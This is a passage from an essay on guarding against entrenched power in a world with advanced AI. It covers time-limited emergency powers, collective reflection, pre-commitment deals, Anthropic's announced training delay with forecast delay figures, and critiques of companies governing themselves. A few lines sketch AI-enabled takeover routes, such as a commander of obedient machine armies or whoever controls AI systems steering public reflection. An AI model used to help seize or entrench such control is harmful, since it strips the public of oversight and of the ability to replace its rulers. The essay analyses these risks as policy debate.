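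An expiry date ends a person's power unless people renew it. The Roman republic appointed dictators in emergencies for at most six months, and for about three centuries they gave up their power. Then soldiers became loyal to their generals. Sulla made himself dictator without a time limit in 82 BC, and Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. An expiry date works only if people will enforce it, so it would not be a reliable limit on an emergency law that gave one person command of an obedient army. If that army were made of machines, engineers could design them to stop working on the expiry date without fresh approval from several bodies, but this would work only if the commander couldn't get anyone to remove the date.

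A guarantee of exit has the same weakness if the ruler provides it. It's more reliable when the alternative already exists, such as a second satellite network or a neighbouring country that takes refugees. But maintaining alternatives costs money every year and seems wasteful until somebody needs them, so governments and firms will be tempted to stop paying for them.

The most ambitious safeguard is a long period of collective reflection before humanity makes any irreversible choice. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests that short periods of reflection could lead to longer ones, just as short periods of entrenchment can. For example, a one-year agreement not to claim other star systems might give governments time to negotiate a ten-year one. This is more promising than settling everything at once. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* gives a binding vote of all humanity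 on every aspect of the future as an example of what realistically would not work.

But someone has to keep order while everyone reflects, and they could decide that the reflection should never end. Whoever controlled the AI systems people used to think things through could also steer the result.

Waiting can also eliminate good options. In *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, finm (2026) points out that some bargains are possible only while people are uncertain, just as a house can be insured only before it burns down. Suppose two countries have equal chances of winning control of vast resources. Having all of them is worth 10 points to either country, and having half is worth 8, because the first half meets its most important needs. The gamble is worth an average of 5 points to each, so both gain by agreeing beforehand to share equally. Once one country has won, it would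 lose 2 points by sharing and gain nothing. Forethought adds that such deals between major powers could leave the future more varied. However, the deals would have to bind the winner, which might by then be too powerful for anyone to enforce them.

### A company that slows itself down

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced steps that resemble some of these safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause because he thinks it is infeasible and would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself.

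Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, and that it paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse had improved. For the first 14 days after training a new frontier model, Anthropic will not use that model for research into making AI more capable. Amodei recommends that the law require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

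Researchers have used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how long these measures would delay AI development. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives median delays to three milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence.

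| Measure | Milestone | Forecast delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
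| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The training delay has so little effect because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. Amodei expects that research to make up some of the lost time, "but far from all". Lifland thinks the forecast of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low, but even a week would be too short to hold a vote. The waiting period has more effect because it applies again to each new model, although researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

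Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days almost laughably short. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and he thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85. Investors did not seem alarmed. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% that day, though share prices move for many reasons.

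Outsiders also have trouble checking what the delay involves. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asks whether Anthropic might simply have finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work. Another replies that an employee would probably expose a sham. The company has let in outside evaluators, but Karpf doubts that they can restrain it. He argues that supervisors work inside banks because governments require it, whereas an AI company can choose its evaluators and may later hire them.

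A public authority could settle such doubts, but the United States has not created one to do so. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, describes a "morally binding" commitment that AI executives signed at the White House in September. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public body the power to punish anyone.

The deeper criticism is that a company cannot authorise itself. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes Sam Altman's view that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, and replies that nobody elected him to make that choice. Bolt (2026), in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, reports that Amodei conceded that "no one" elected him either. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker and the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, accuses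 Anthropic of a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

A company doesn't need the public's permission to slow down, but in January Anthropic will also decide whether its precautions are good enough to start again, and that decision affects other people's risk. Amodei himself wants governments to be able to block dangerous training and releases. Lifland agrees, despite expecting many problems, because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. He also thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require a deal with China. Anthropic's measures are useful practice for such a deal, but the company keeps the same power to decide as before.

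### Rules worth making permanent

Preventing entrenchment may require some lock-in. If every rule is open to change, a majority can vote to abolish elections, and later majorities cannot vote to restore them. Karnofsky accepts on his blog, Cold Takes, that some kinds of lock-in, such as protections for human rights, could be good. A permanent ban on slavery, or on armies that obey one person, would rule out a few possible futures to keep many others open.

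Even if consent were required, people could make their own mistakes permanent. In early 1861, two-thirds of both houses of the US Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred Congress from ever abolishing slavery in the states. Its supporters hoped to prevent a civil war. Only a handful of states ratified it before the war made it irrelevant, and in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. If the earlier amendment had succeeded, a large and properly elected majority would have entrenched one of the worst forms of domination in history.

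Permanent rules are therefore safest when they protect people's ability to object and to change their rulers, and leave other questions open. For example, they could protect the right to criticise the government without fixing a particular tax system or religion. Even the best rules need interpretation as circumstances change. In 1861, for example, nobody could have said whether a digital mind was a person whom a ban on slavery should protect.

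A society could make such rules very hard, but not impossible, to repeal, for example by requiring two large majorities twenty years apart. One frightened generation could then not abolish elections by itself, but a later one could still correct a rule that turned out to be unjust. The delay would also protect the rules from a leader who was popular for a decade, but not from one with an obedient army. People would therefore have to adopt the rules, and divide command of the machines, before anyone had such an army.
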